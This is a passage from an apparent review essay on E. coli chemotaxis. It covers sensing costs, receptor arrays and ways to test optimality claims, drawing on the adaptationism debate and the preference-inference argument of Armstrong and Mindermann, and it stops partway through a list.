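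Chen, Leighton and colleagues (2026), in *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation*, used a simpler model that they could apply directly to recorded tracks. A cell is either running or tumbling, and either heading up or heading down. Reactive information flows from its direction to its next action, and active information flows from its actions to its next direction. For weak responses, their formula for performance is proportional to

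A·√(reactive) + B·√(reactive × active) − C·(reactive),

where A, B and C depend on the rates of tumbling and turning. The first term is the square-root law of 2021. The second is usually the largest and adds the benefit of a cell's influence on its own heading. In the 2021 law, the swimming parameters in F and D_r account for how long a heading lasts. Across many settings of the simple model, the square root of the reactive information alone explained about 40 per cent of the variation in performance, while the full formula explained about 95 per cent.

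Different combinations of the two flows can perform equally well. In one version of the model, the tumble rate is K when the cell is heading down and 1/K when it is heading up, and the heading reverses at rate 1 during tumbles and at rate α during runs. All rates are relative to the rate at which tumbles end. The difference between the fractions of time spent running up and running down is then

(K − 1)/[(K + 1)(1 + 3α)].

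A cell with K = 2 and α = 0.04 and a cell with K = 5 and α = 0.41 both score 0.3. The first responds weakly but keeps its heading for a long time, while the second often loses its heading but tumbles 25 times as often when moving down the gradient as when moving up it.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 5,000 hours of E. coli tracks, which they grouped by the fraction of time that cells spent tumbling. The flows of active and reactive information were both around 0.01 bits per second, in line with the rate measured from kinase activity. One group had more active information, tumbled less and made runs better aligned with the gradient. It climbed at 0.4 micrometres a second. Another group had more reactive information, tumbled more and climbed at 0.45 micrometres a second.

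How information divides into two flows depends on how we define the flows. Chen and colleagues reduced each track to two actions and two directions, and estimated the flows from one time step to the next. Das and ten Wolde used the whole past and found that one-step estimates could not determine performance in their model of cells that sense across their bodies. What a cell needs in order to navigate also depends on the definitions. Das and ten Wolde's theory implies that a cell cannot climb without feedback information, but cells in Chen and colleagues' model can climb even when they have no active information.

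The two groups' similar speeds were measured directly from the tracks, so they do not depend on these definitions. Cells that differ markedly in how often they tumble can climb almost equally fast, so a high climbing speed does not show that a cell swims in one particular, finely tuned way.

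## What sensing costs and what chemotaxis is worth

E. coli could climb gradients several times as fast with a better sensor, yet it has not evolved one. Mattingly and colleagues conclude that constraints specific to the cell have shaped its sensing more than the physical limit has, but they do not identify those constraints. The hundredfold shortfall in sensing could arise because no arrangement of proteins the bacterium could evolve would sense much better, or because a better sensor would reduce growth more than it would increase it.

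A small calculation shows how far an economical cell might fall short. Climbing speed grows at best as the square root of the information rate I. Suppose the cell gains b√I in growth from climbing and loses kI by making and running the sensor. The net gain is greatest when

I = (b/2k)².

If the cost per bit halves, the best information rate quadruples and the cell climbs twice as fast. The formula does not include the physical limit, so the best rate could be half the limit or a millionth of it. A high enough assumed cost can explain any shortfall from the limit, so the argument depends on accurate measurements of b and k.

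### Receptors, messengers and energy

*How biochemical resources determine fundamental limits in cellular sensing* (Govern and ten Wolde, 2013) presents the most general theory of the resources that sensing requires. It begins with networks that consume no fuel, in which a messenger protein binds to receptors and unbinds. The binding disturbs the receptors, which adds at least as much noise as a slow messenger removes by averaging their past states. With R independent receptors, the squared error in concentration in such a network cannot fall below 4/R, however the rest of it is built.

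A cell can use past receptor states only if it stores them in a form that no longer acts on the receptor. E. coli does this by phosphorylating CheY. In the theory, each messenger molecule that meets a receptor records the receptor's state at that moment, and the cell estimates the concentration from all the records it currently holds.

Three things limit the number of useful records. A receptor has to change state before it can supply anything new, which takes about a correlation time τ_c, so R receptors supply about R·τ_r/τ_c independent records during an averaging time τ_r. Each of the X messenger molecules can hold only one record, however many receptors it has met. And a reliable record takes at least 4 units of thermal energy, because with less the reactions run backwards too often. If w is the energy spent during the averaging time, in the same units, the squared error is at least the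 largest of

4/(R·τ_r/τ_c), 4/X and 4/w.

Take 5,000 receptors, an averaging time of four correlation times, 10,000 messengers and ample energy. The receptors could supply 20,000 records, enough for an error of 1.4 per cent, but the messengers can hold only 10,000, so the error is 2 per cent. Extra receptors would be wasted. An economical cell therefore makes the three limits equal:

R·τ_r/τ_c ≈ X ≈ w.

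In their later paper, *Optimal resource allocation in cellular sensing systems* (2014), Govern and ten Wolde report that E. coli obeys this rule. According to the preprint, E. coli has 3 to 4 times as many CheY molecules as receptors, so the averaging time τ_r should be 3 to 4 times the correlation time τ_c. Phosphorylated CheY lasts about 100 milliseconds, from which they calculated an averaging time of 30 milliseconds and predicted a correlation time of about 10 milliseconds. They estimated the actual correlation time as 1 to 10 milliseconds from the rate at which aspartate leaves its receptor.

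The predicted and estimated correlation times agree less closely than they appear to. They put the rate of leaving at 100 to 1,000 per second and estimate the correlation time, τ_c, as half the inverse of that rate, or 0.5 to 5 milliseconds. When a third of the CheY is phosphorylated, their definition of the averaging time gives about 67 milliseconds rather than 30. The predicted correlation time is then about 20 milliseconds, roughly 4 to 40 times the estimate. The comparison did not include energy. Cells phosphorylate CheY with ATP, their main fuel, and each ATP molecule releases about 20 units of thermal energy, five times the minimum for a record.

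A more serious difficulty is that the rule concerns the wrong noise. It covers attractant binding, which fluctuates over milliseconds, and the copying of receptor states into CheY. The loss that Mattingly and colleagues measured occurs in the kinase, before any copying. It comes from fluctuations that last several seconds, so averaging for a tenth of a second does not remove them.

The rule also doesn't determine the total resources a cell should devote to sensing. *Predicting concentration changes via discrete sampling* (2024) applies similar reasoning to changing concentrations and finds that the error keeps falling as the cell devotes more protein to sensing. A cell could therefore divide its resources well by this theory and still devote far too few to sensing, or more than chemotaxis is worth.

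### The cost of memory

Adaptation also takes energy. CheR obtains methyl groups from a fuel molecule, S-adenosylmethionine, and this keeps the cycle of adding and removing them running in one direction. Without fuel, kinase activity could not return to the same level at every concentration. In models of this kind of feedback, the power required varies roughly as

(speed of adaptation) × log(ε₀/ε),

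where ε is the error that remains after adaptation and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the speed doubles the power. Reducing the error from 10 to 1 per cent takes as much extra power as reducing it from 1 to 0.1 per cent, so accuracy is cheap compared with speed. Experiments on E. coli fit this picture. As cells in a nutrient-poor medium ran low on energy, they adapted more slowly but just as accurately.

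Accuracy here means that activity returns to its resting level on average. A cell could adapt perfectly while its kinase activity fluctuated widely, so the relation does not give the energy needed to reduce these fluctuations. A calculation in *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation* suggests that signals add little to the cell's energy use. Responding and adapting to one step in concentration took about 10 per cent of the energy the pathway used over the same period just to keep running, and the cell gained less than one bit of information.

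How long a cell's memory lasts may matter more than the energy it uses. Tjalma, Galstyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction*, asked what a cell with a limited number of proteins should remember to predict how the concentration is about to change. An earlier simulation study, *Optimal Prediction by Cellular Signaling Networks* (2015), supports this choice of objective, because information about the future concentration itself did not track how well simulated cells climbed the gradient.

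The theory gives a reason for adaptation. A cell may meet background concentrations anywhere between the dissociation constants of its inactive and active receptors, which Tjalma and colleagues put at 18 and 2,900 micromolar for methylaspartate. The concentration changes by far less than this range during one run. The current level is therefore almost no help in predicting whether the concentration will rise or fall next, and the best response ignores the level and depends on how the concentration is changing.

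Ideally the cell would measure the change in concentration over an instant, but a short memory gives a weak signal. When concentration rises steadily at rate s, kinase activity shifts by an amount proportional to s·τ_m, where τ_m is the adaptation time, which sets the length of the memory. If the memory is ten times shorter, the shift is ten times smaller, and noise from the later stages can easily hide it. A longer memory gives a stronger response but mixes in information from headings the cell no longer follows.

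We can see the trade-off in a simplified version of the model, in which the later stages add a fixed amount of noise. Let u be the adaptation time divided by the time for which the signal stays correlated, and let S be the strength of the signal relative to the noise, which grows as the square of the gradient's steepness. A single reading of the output then accounts for a fraction

S·u²/[(1 + u)² + S·u²·(1 + u)]

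of the variance in the present signal. With the correlation time of 0.9 seconds that Tjalma and colleagues used, this gives:

| Signal strength, S | Best adaptation time | Accuracy with 1 s, relative to best | Accuracy with 10 s, relative to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 41 s | 30% | 91% |
| 0.02 | 9 s | 39% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.6 s | 91% | 39% |

For weak signals, the best adaptation time is inversely proportional to the steepness of the gradient. Strong and colleagues found the same relationship using a different method.

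In the full model, Tjalma and colleagues limit the cell to a total of 10,000 receptor and readout units and compare the optimum with E. coli's adaptation time of about 10 seconds. In gradients shallower than about 0.2 per millimetre, E. coli predicts almost as well as possible. In steeper gradients, it stores more information about the past than the optimal cell does but predicts the future less well. They infer that evolution has tuned the system to shallow gradients.

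This explains the averaging time better than earlier attempts did, because the gradients that fit are ones E. coli has been shown to climb. It may also explain why the cell's memory is several times longer than the optimum in Nakamura and Kobayashi's filter, which has no noisy later stages to overcome. The inference about evolution is weaker, because any fixed adaptation time will suit some range of gradients, however it arose, and because the model's clusters fluctuate independently, whereas receptors in a real array influence their neighbours.

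Tjalma and colleagues also found that a resource-efficient cell generally should not reach the information bound. The bits that best predict the future take more resources to collect, and the cell does better by collecting a larger number of less predictive bits that take fewer. This is a good general reason not to equate a shortfall in bits with bad design. But their bound is the most a cell can predict from a given amount of stored information, and their model of chemotaxis leaves out arrival noise, so they can't be used to predict whether a resource-efficient cell would use a half, a hundredth or a thousandth of the information in molecule arrivals.

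### Amplification near a critical point

Clustering receptors makes a faint signal easier for later stages to detect. The measured gain implies groups of about 14 receptor pairs, which respond 14 times as strongly as pairs that switch alone.

Amplification does not necessarily make the kinase itself more informative. Suppose ten receptor pairs switch together instead of separately. Their average activity responds ten times as strongly, and the standard deviation of its random fluctuations is about three times as large, so a single reading has about three times the signal-to-noise ratio. But if the group also takes ten times as long to change state, the cell gets a tenth as many independent readings in each run, which cancels the advantage.

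Noise in the methylation memory is even harder to avoid, because N multiplies both log c and the methylation term in the standard receptor formula. An unwanted change in methylation is therefore amplified by the same factor as a real change in concentration.

The size of the measured fluctuations suggests that more than 14 receptor pairs often switch together. *Lattice ultrasensitivity produces large gain in E. coli chemosensing* (2024) points out that if an array consisted of independent groups, the variance of its activity would be inversely proportional to the number of groups. The activity of a cell with 5,000 receptor pairs in independent groups of 14 should therefore fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.026. The measured standard deviation is about 0.08. Even if methylation causes half of the variance, the array alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.057.

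A lattice in which each unit influences its neighbours can produce large fluctuations of this kind. With weak coupling, the units flip almost independently and the gain is low. With strong coupling, the whole array locks on or off and a small signal cannot switch it. Near the critical coupling strength between these regimes, gain and noise are both high, and the array responds and recovers slowly.

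Keegstra and colleagues measured near-critical coupling in mutants with a single receptor type. Normal cells mix several receptor types and keep changing their methylation. According to the same work, disorder in the array removes the harmful slowing while preserving much of the gain. The researchers regard this balance of gain and speed as a design principle.

The coupling between neighbours can be close to critical even when the array as a whole is strongly biased towards on or off. *Bacterial chemosensory arrays provide cells a critical sense of smell*, a post about the research, explains that the array is normally far from its tipping point, and that the whole-array flips appear only when experimenters bring it close. A normal cell therefore need not show the extreme gain and noise of the mutants.

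Near-critical coupling would be evidence of optimal sensing if the information rate peaked at that coupling, but nobody has shown that it does. Tom Shimizu, one of the researchers, lists how the tuning affects the information cells collect among the open questions in *bacterial brains on the brink of order and disorder*, an announcement by AMOLF, the Dutch institute where much of the work took place.

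It is also uncertain how much of the amplification consumes energy. Methylation shifts the concentration at which the kinase responds by orders of magnitude, but shifts the concentration at which attractant binds much less. *Resolving the binding-kinase discrepancy in bacterial chemotaxis* (2023) tested equilibrium models, in which receptors and kinases only exchange thermal energy, against both binding and kinase data. Its Ising models, the standard lattice models in which neighbours tend to align, could not fit both datasets at once with any cluster size or coupling strength.

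The mutants' flips also suggest that the array operates out of equilibrium, because switching on follows a different course from switching off, which an equilibrium lattice cannot reproduce. The model in *Time-reversal symmetry breaking in the chemosensory array* (2023) matches the measured flips only when energy consumption is large and the coupling is close to critical. In the model, the energy makes the response both larger and faster. If this is right, a cell could loosen the trade-off between size and speed by using more energy.

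*Lattice ultrasensitivity produces large gain in E. coli chemosensing* proposes another mechanism, in which neighbouring kinases switch one another on and off through enzymatic reactions that the receptors control. This lattice also has a critical point, where activity can barely spread across the array, but it can achieve any gain without precise tuning of the coupling if some reactions are much faster than others. To sense better with this mechanism, the cell has to maintain that difference in speed and supply the reactions with energy, whereas with the previous mechanism it has to hold its coupling near a particular value.

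### Other demands on the receptor array

Receptor arrays have to measure aspartate over a wide range of concentrations, which constrains their design. The limited number of methylation sites restricts how large a change they can adapt to, a problem that Kharbanda and Sabass (2024) analyse in an idealised model. For methylaspartate, the two dissociation constants differ 160-fold. If four methyl groups per receptor have to cover that range, each must shift the concentration at which the receptor is most sensitive by a factor of about 3.6 on average. Each random addition or removal of a methyl group therefore causes a large error in that receptor, which the cell can reduce only by averaging over many receptors.

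A receptor with a narrower range could use smaller steps and would have a steadier memory, but the wider range could not explain most of the shortfall. Colin and colleagues found that methylation contributes only about half of the slow noise, so removing all the methylation noise would roughly double the information rate.

Sharing the array between attractants could matter more. Suppose that a third of the receptors are Tar, which binds aspartate, and that replacing the rest with Tar would triple the response to aspartate. If the noise stayed the same, the information rate would rise ninefold, but the cell would no longer sense serine and the sugars. The noise would probably change, though, since Keegstra and colleagues saw the whole array flip in mutants with a single receptor type.

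At present, noise downstream of the kinase does not seem large enough to make a better kinase pointless. If a cell has 5,000 CheY molecules, a third of them phosphorylated, and each keeps its phosphate for about 0.1 seconds, then chance variation in the number phosphorylated would look like a change of roughly 0.006 in kinase activity between successive one-second averages. The kinase's own fluctuations change its activity by about 0.03, so their variance is some 25 times as large. By the equal-limits rule, E. coli has far more CheY than such a noisy kinase justifies. It may need the excess for other reasons, because each motor responds only to the few CheY molecules that bind to it, not to the whole pool. Even so, the speeds at which cells climb gradients show that much of the kinase's information reaches the tumbles.

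### Measuring the benefit

Chemotaxis helps bacteria only where there are gradients worth following. Mattingly and colleagues note that in structured environments it gives cells an advantage beyond that of swimming alone. Ni, Colin and colleagues (2020) asked whether cells adjust the resources they devote to motility to match this advantage, in *Growth-rate dependent resource investment in bacterial motile behavior*. They grew E. coli on nutrients of different quality and compared the resources devoted to motility with the reproductive advantage of chemotaxis.

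In poorer conditions, where cells grew more slowly, they devoted more resources to motility, in proportion to the advantage of following gradients. They did so even without gradients, which suggests that they prepare for gradients instead of reacting to them. Chemotaxis also helped in initially uniform cultures, probably because the cells created local gradients by consuming nutrients and excreting by-products that other cells could use.

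This is some of the best evidence that E. coli balances the burden of chemotaxis against its benefits, because the experiment measured both under several conditions. But the evidence concerns the total resources devoted to swimming and sensing together. A cell could make the right number of flagella for its surroundings and still have a needlessly noisy kinase. Extending the argument to sensing alone would require knowing how much growth a cell gains when its information rate rises but its swimming apparatus stays the same.

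*Environment determines evolutionary trajectory in a constrained phenotypic space* (Fraebel, Mickalide and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that made the benefit of moving very large by repeatedly selecting the E. coli that spread furthest through soft agar. Cells that evolved in a rich medium swam faster but grew more slowly, while those that evolved in a minimal medium grew faster but swam more slowly. Both populations spread faster than their ancestors because spreading depends on growth as well as swimming. Mutations that improved one tended to worsen the other.

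In the gels of Bai and colleagues, described earlier, bacteria evolved to spread faster without growing faster, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Both experiments provide evidence about growth, swimming and run length, but not about whether the evolved cells also sensed more accurately. They might not have needed to, because bacteria that migrate together create steep gradients, in which even a poor sensor supplies a useful amount of information.

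In nature, nutrients often come in short-lived patches. Carrara, Brumley and colleagues (2026), in *Microscale patchiness controls resource acquisition in populations of foraging bacteria*, recreated such conditions for Vibrio anguillarum (formerly Vibrio ordalii), the marine species whose closeness to the physical limit is disputed. They filled a chamber 1 centimetre square with bacteria and glutamate that stayed chemically bound until a flash of light released it. A computer triggered a pulse of glutamate at a random place every 5 to 105 seconds, while a microscope recorded the positions of tens of thousands of cells over several hours.

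Chemotaxis made the largest relative difference where patches were sparse. At the lowest average concentration, 0.4 micromolar, about 37 per cent of cells were in places with more than twice the average. At 8.1 micromolar, where pulses were frequent and patches overlapped, 9 per cent were. The cells at 8.1 micromolar still met more glutamate overall, despite their smaller relative enrichment.

The theory behind the experiment can be used to estimate roughly how much a less noisy sensor would help. It treats a patch as detectable while the change a swimming cell encounters exceeds the cell's sensory noise. In these experiments, patches were detectable for about 90 to 200 seconds, up to 0.5 to 1.1 millimetres away. Where the background is negligible, the detectable lifetime is inversely proportional to the noise, and the maximum distance grows as the square root of the lifetime. Reducing the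 noise tenfold would let cells detect a patch for ten times as long and from about three times as far. In a high background, the factors would be about 4.6 and 2.2.

These gains would be large if they translated into food, but turbulence in the sea can destroy a patch well before diffusion does, and a distant cell has to arrive before the food is gone. The theory also assumes that the noise comes from the random arrival of molecules. Its predicted patch sizes matched how widely the bacteria clustered, but the predictions covered only a little more than a twofold range, so the match cannot rule out internal noise that grows differently with concentration.

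Carrara and colleagues measured the glutamate around each cell as a proxy for uptake, and did not measure growth. They found that cells swam more slowly as the hours passed but followed gradients more precisely, so their exposure to glutamate stayed about the same. If this greater precision came from better signalling and not just from different swimming, the cells' earlier accuracy could not have been a hard limit. To apply either result to E. coli, we would need similar measurements in an environment like the gut, where the patches, flow and competitors are different.

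### How to tell a constraint from a cost

The most direct test would be to change the amount of one protein at a time and measure the information rate, climbing speed and growth together. Govern and ten Wolde proposed comparing growth and chemotaxis across bacteria that make different amounts of the signalling proteins, including non-working versions of those proteins. The non-working versions would show how much making a protein slows growth when the cell gets no benefit from using it.

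A first experiment could double the number of receptors. If the noise comes from many independent groups of receptors, this should leave the gain unchanged, halve the variance of the noise and nearly double the information rate in shallow gradients. If the strain gained this information but grew more slowly, that would suggest a tradeoff between sensing and growth. If the information rate hardly rose because the larger array fluctuated as a whole, interactions between receptors would be the limiting factor.

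Experiments on mutants could show whether the array's other tasks limit how well it senses. Experimenters could measure both gain and noise in normal cells, in cells that have only Tar but keep their adaptation enzymes, and in mutants whose receptors are more weakly or more strongly coupled. If the Tar-only strain had a much higher information rate for aspartate, that would show that proteins E. coli already makes can sense aspartate better, and that the normal mixture of receptors trades accuracy for breadth. If the rate peaked at the normal coupling, the claim that near-critical arrays are well tuned would have much stronger support.

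Differences between genetically identical cells could be used to test, without any engineering, whether the typical cell is at a hard limit. The estimate that a cell at the 95th percentile comes five times closer to the physical limit assumes that gain and noise vary independently. FRET could measure both in the same cell, noise from its activity at constant concentration and gain from its responses to small steps in concentration. If cells with a higher gain also have proportionately more noise, so that G²/Dn barely varies, the array probably imposes a trade-off that changes in protein numbers cannot remove. If some cells instead obtain several times as much information as the typical cell, the typical cell is not at a hard limit, and the next step would be to test whether the better sensors grow more slowly or work over a narrower range of concentrations.

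Reducing a cell's energy supply while recording its kinase activity can test whether energy helps suppress signalling noise. If the harmful fluctuations grow as the supply falls while the gain stays the same, energy does help, and a cell might sense better by using more of it. Slower adaptation alone would not show this, because a slower memory can raise or lower the information rate.

Finally, researchers could select bacteria for climbing gradients of 0.1 per millimetre or less, where information is scarce, keeping the gradient fixed so that the bacteria cannot steepen it. They would measure the information rate before and after selection. A large increase would show that the ancestors could have sensed better, and researchers could then measure how much the improvement slowed growth. A failure to improve would be harder to interpret, since better sensing might require several mutations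 that help only in combination.

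## When an optimality claim predicts and when it only redescribes

Until experimenters measure how much growth E. coli would lose by sensing better, a theorist can explain any shortfall by assuming a suitable loss. In the earlier example, a cell that gains b√I in growth from climbing and loses kI by running its sensor does best at the information rate I = (b/2k)². If b = 1, the optimal rate is 1 when k = 0.5 and 0.01 when k = 5, so a tenfold increase in the assumed k accounts for a hundredfold shortfall. If nobody has measured k, the theorist can calculate the k that fits the cell's actual information rate and call the cell optimal whatever that rate is.

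### Why some objective always fits

The choice of objective allows the same freedom. A constant objective gives every behaviour the same score, so every behaviour maximises it, including E. coli's. A less trivial objective adds a point each time a cell does what E. coli would do in the same situation. Only E. coli's behaviour maximises this objective, but the objective is just a description of that behaviour. If the bacterium instead tumbled more often when attractant increased, an objective built in the same way would fit just as well.

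Every behaviour maximises some objective. Even when the objective is fixed, any shortfall can be explained by assuming a penalty that makes the behaviour the best compromise. Calling a behaviour optimal therefore rules nothing out unless evidence other than the behaviour itself restricts both the objective and the penalty.

A sensing cost k fitted to one measurement only redescribes that measurement, but it can still predict others. Suppose a theorist calculates k from cells in one environment, then lets them adapt to another where climbing is worth twice as much but k is unchanged. The formula predicts that the adapted cells will have four times the information rate, and an experiment could show that they don't.

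### The debate over adaptationism

Biologists have argued about this problem for decades. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues for dividing organisms into separate traits and explaining each as the best solution to some problem. They complained that when one such explanation failed, its supporters proposed another instead of asking whether the trait was an adaptation at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their paper as an important event in an already long-standing debate.

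Resting a dome on arches leaves tapering spaces between the arches, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. In their main example, St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fit these spaces so well that the spaces seem to exist for the mosaics, though they are a by-product of the construction. Traits can likewise be by-products of other traits, or results of chance or ancestry. One candidate in chemotaxis is the receptor curve that Nakamura and Kobayashi matched to Bayes's rule, since any two-state molecule in equilibrium follows that curve.

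Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in 1990 as tests of biologists' understanding of adaptations and constraints, not as demonstrations that selection produces optimal solutions. On this view, a mismatch between model and observation means that an assumption about the objective or the constraints is wrong. The failure of Berg and Purcell's prediction that receptors would be dispersed was useful in this way, because it drew attention to what clustering does for the cell. But if researchers never test optimality itself, a match cannot count as evidence for it either.

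Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "adaptationism". Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, distinguishes the claim that selection is powerful enough to explain most traits, the view that apparent design is the most important thing for biology to explain, and the advice to look for adaptations first because this is a productive way to do research. The advice could be good even if the claim about selection were false. Parker and Maynard Smith's defence mostly supports the advice, while Gould and Lewontin criticise both the advice and the claim.

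Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, proposed a way to test the claim about nature. They distinguish three statements about a trait, in increasing order of strength:

- Natural selection played some role in its evolution.
- Natural selection was an important cause.
- Natural selection is a sufficient explanation, and the trait is locally optimal, meaning the best of the variants that could realistically have competed in that population.

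Selection can play a role without being important. If a gene variant has a small advantage s in a population of effective size N, and 2Ns is far below 1, chance largely determines whether the variant spreads. With N = 1,000 and s = 0.00001, for example, 2Ns is 0.02. Even when selection is important, it may not be enough to make the whole population optimal. If the fittest animals carry two different versions of a gene, selection cannot do so because their offspring will not all inherit both.

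Orzack and Sober define adaptationism as the view that the strongest statement holds for most traits above the molecular level. They exclude molecular traits because adaptationists often concede that selection may not explain them. Many of the claims about E. coli concern the numbers, positions and reaction rates of proteins, so it is debatable whether adaptationism in this sense covers them.

To test the strongest statement, a researcher builds a model in which selection acts without chance effects, mutation, migration or genetic obstacles. The model's numerical predictions must fit the data by a statistical standard chosen in advance. Without such a standard, people can interpret the same data in opposite ways. Orzack and Sober describe a set of sex ratios in which two researchers saw "incredible precision" and another saw "a great deal of scatter".

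The test also requires individuals to fit the prediction equally well, because a population's average can match it when individuals do not. Suppose a model predicts that every animal will choose option A 60 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of animals always choose A and the rest never do, the average matches the prediction, but no individual behaves optimally. Orzack and Sober found only two sets of studies with the data to check this. One concerned digger wasps in New Hampshire, which either dig a nest or enter another female's. The mix of the two behaviours did not differ significantly from the prediction, nor did it differ significantly between females.

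Critics objected that adaptationism is untestable, because a researcher can always replace a failed optimality model with a new one. Orzack and Sober reply that stories about chance and constraint are just as easy to invent, so the objection would apply equally to the opposing view. They recommend testing many specific models and counting the successes and failures. In *Testing Adaptationism*, a reprinted comment on this proposal, Brandon and Rausher (2017) consider both its definition of adaptationism and its test seriously flawed.

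A good fit does not rule out other causes. Orzack and Sober acknowledge this with an example in which a model based on selection and a model without it predict the same distribution. Counting how often optimality models succeed is also informative only if the traits are a fair sample, and researchers tend to choose traits that already look well designed. For example, E. coli chemotaxis attracted physicists partly because it seemed close to a physical limit.

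If selection had made E. coli climb as fast as its information allows, its climbing efficiency would be 1. The measured value is 0.66 ± 0.05, which is below 1 by almost seven times the stated uncertainty. Selection for fast climbing may therefore have been important, but by Orzack and Sober's standard it does not suffice to explain how the cell uses its information. The data also lack the kind of variation their test requires. They let a genetic strain's average stand in for an individual, so the natural comparison for bacteria would be between wild strains, but Mattingly and colleagues used laboratory bacteria.

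### Measuring how strongly a system is optimised

A cell can be close to an optimum without being exactly at it. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, developed a method that measures how close. They turn an optimality theory into a prior, which is a statement of how probable each possible set of parameters is before one looks at the data:

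P(θ) ∝ exp[β·U(θ)].

Here θ stands for the system's parameters, U is the objective, and β is the strength of optimisation. When β is 0, the objective has no effect and every set of parameters is equally probable. As β grows, the probability concentrates on parameters with higher values of U. If a system has only two possible settings, with U values of 1 and 0, the better setting has a probability of 50 per cent when β = 0, 88 per cent when β = 2, and more than 99 per cent when β = 5.

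The researcher then finds the value of β that makes the data most probable and tests whether it explains the data significantly better than β = 0. When the data determine the parameters precisely, this test reduces to checking how often randomly chosen parameters would score as high as the real ones. Normalised utility separately measures the size of the effect. It is 0 for the average of random parameters and 1 for the best possible ones.

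Młynarski and colleagues used the method to test the theory that each neuron in the macaque visual cortex should respond strongly to a few natural images and hardly at all to the rest. Of the 250 neurons in the data, 204 scored higher than 95 per cent of a million randomly generated ones. The population's normalised utility was 0.69. The data thus strongly support some optimisation for this objective, but the neurons are well short of the optimum.

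The method can also compare objectives. In 117 cells from rat retinas, the theory that the cells signal the difference between the present light and the light predicted from the recent past gave a normalised utility of 0.85. A rival theory, that they transmit as much information as possible about the light at each instant, gave a negative β, meaning that the cells avoided settings that would have been good for that objective. No comparison this decisive exists for E. coli's response to a short pulse, because several objectives predict nearly the same two lobes.

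A rough calculation illustrates how the test from Młynarski and colleagues, who did not study chemotaxis, would apply to it. In Strong and colleagues' model of a fully informed cell, E. coli's tumble fraction corresponds to a tumbling threshold of 90 degrees and a climbing speed of 0.58 times the swimming speed. The best threshold gives 0.60, and thresholds drawn at random between 0 and 180 degrees give 0.32 on average. With the random average set to 0 and the best threshold to 1, E. coli's normalised utility is about 0.93.

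Every threshold from about 69 to 90 degrees does at least as well. A random threshold has a 12 per cent chance of falling in this range, so the result would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If we randomly draw the fraction of directions that the cell accepts, instead of the angle, the chance rises to 18 per cent. Młynarski and colleagues note that the choice of parameters and their allowed range can affect such results.

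Passing the test would not show that selection for the proposed objective was responsible. The null hypothesis is that the parameters are a random draw from all physically possible values. Even without selection for that objective, evolution would not produce such a draw, because a bacterium inherits most of its parameters from ancestors that survived. A high score could also be a by-product of selection for something else.

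Adjustable objectives cause a further problem. Młynarski and colleagues criticise tuning a constraint by hand until the prediction looks right, because this can amount to overfitting. Their method instead estimates the unknown quantities and the strength of optimisation together. But they warn that the more flexible an objective is, the easier it becomes to call a system optimal. If the objective can take any shape, the method only finds what the system would be maximising if it were optimal.

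### Working backwards from behaviour

Some researchers make this calculation deliberately. Vakilipoor, Konrad and Schäfer (2025), in *Inferring the Chemotaxis Distortion Function from Cellular Decision Strategies*, assume that cells make optimal decisions and infer the objective from the decisions. They use rate-distortion theory, which also supplies the limit on E. coli's climbing speed. In this theory, a distortion function d(x,y) gives the penalty for response y in situation x. The strategy that needs the least information to keep the average penalty below a given level is

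P(y|x) ∝ P(y)·exp[−λ·d(x,y)],

where P(y|x) is the probability of the response in that situation, P(y) is its overall probability, and λ sets how much weight the penalties carry. Turning the formula round gives

d(x,y) = −(1/λ)·log[P(y|x)/P(y)] + an arbitrary function of x.

A response that becomes more common than usual in some situation thus has a low penalty there. Suppose a cell is equally likely to be heading up or down a gradient. In a short interval, it tumbles with probability 0.08 if it is heading up and 0.12 if it is heading down, or 0.10 overall. If λ = 1 and the better action in each situation has zero penalty, the penalty is 0.25 for tumbling on the way up and 0.20 for running on the way down, which favors climbing the gradient.

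The calculation would work equally well on a cell with the two probabilities exchanged. It would return penalties for running when the cell is moving up the gradient and tumbling when it is moving down, and the cell would look like an optimal avoider of food. Almost any strategy is optimal under some penalty function, as long as every response sometimes occurs in every situation, so the method cannot test whether the cell is optimal.

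The method also cannot determine λ and the size of the penalties separately, because doubling one and halving the other leaves the behaviour unchanged. It cannot compare how bad two situations are for the cell either, because of the arbitrary function of x. If the cell behaves optimally, the method can recover the relative penalties for different responses in the same situation. Vakilipoor and colleagues confirmed this with simulated cells that chose between life and death according to known penalties. The method recovered the shape of the penalties, but not their scale.

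Vakilipoor and colleagues also used simulated decisions when they applied their method to chemotaxis. The decisions came from a model of the slime mould Dictyostelium, in which receptors around the edge of the cell bind attractant and the cell is more likely to move towards the side with more occupied receptors. The researchers simulated 20 million decisions for each of eight values of h, a number that sets how strongly the cell amplifies the difference between sides. The inferred penalty was lowest for movement towards the source and, at the lowest amplification, resembled the cosine function that earlier theorists had assumed. Higher amplification gave larger penalties with steeper slopes, and the researchers concluded that the cell's criterion for a good decision changes with its internal state.

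The result has a simpler explanation. In the model, the probability of moving in a direction is proportional to a measure of receptor occupancy there, raised to the power h. If we ignore the randomness of binding, taking the logarithm turns the power into a multiplier, so the penalties for h = 3 are three times those for h = 1. The method cannot identify the overall scale of the penalties, so the same simulations are compatible with a cell whose criterion never changes and whose responses become more precise. Random binding changes the shape of the penalties somewhat, and only that change could be evidence of a new criterion.

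Researchers could test an inferred objective by using it to predict behaviour in new conditions. They could infer the penalties from E. coli's tumbles in one gradient, hold them fixed, and predict its tumbles in a gradient that provides more information. Only λ could then vary, and adjusting a single number could not account for every possible change in behaviour.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the difficulty is more general. It considers AI systems that learn what people want by observing them. Because people make systematic mistakes, the system has to infer both a person's goals and the way the person turns goals into actions, which the paper calls a planner. If R is the goal and p is the planner, the system observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

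Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the goal and always produce the same behaviour. Applied to a bacterium, at least three accounts fit the same tracks:

- The cell seeks attractant and acts competently.
- The cell seeks to avoid attractant and always does the opposite of what would help.
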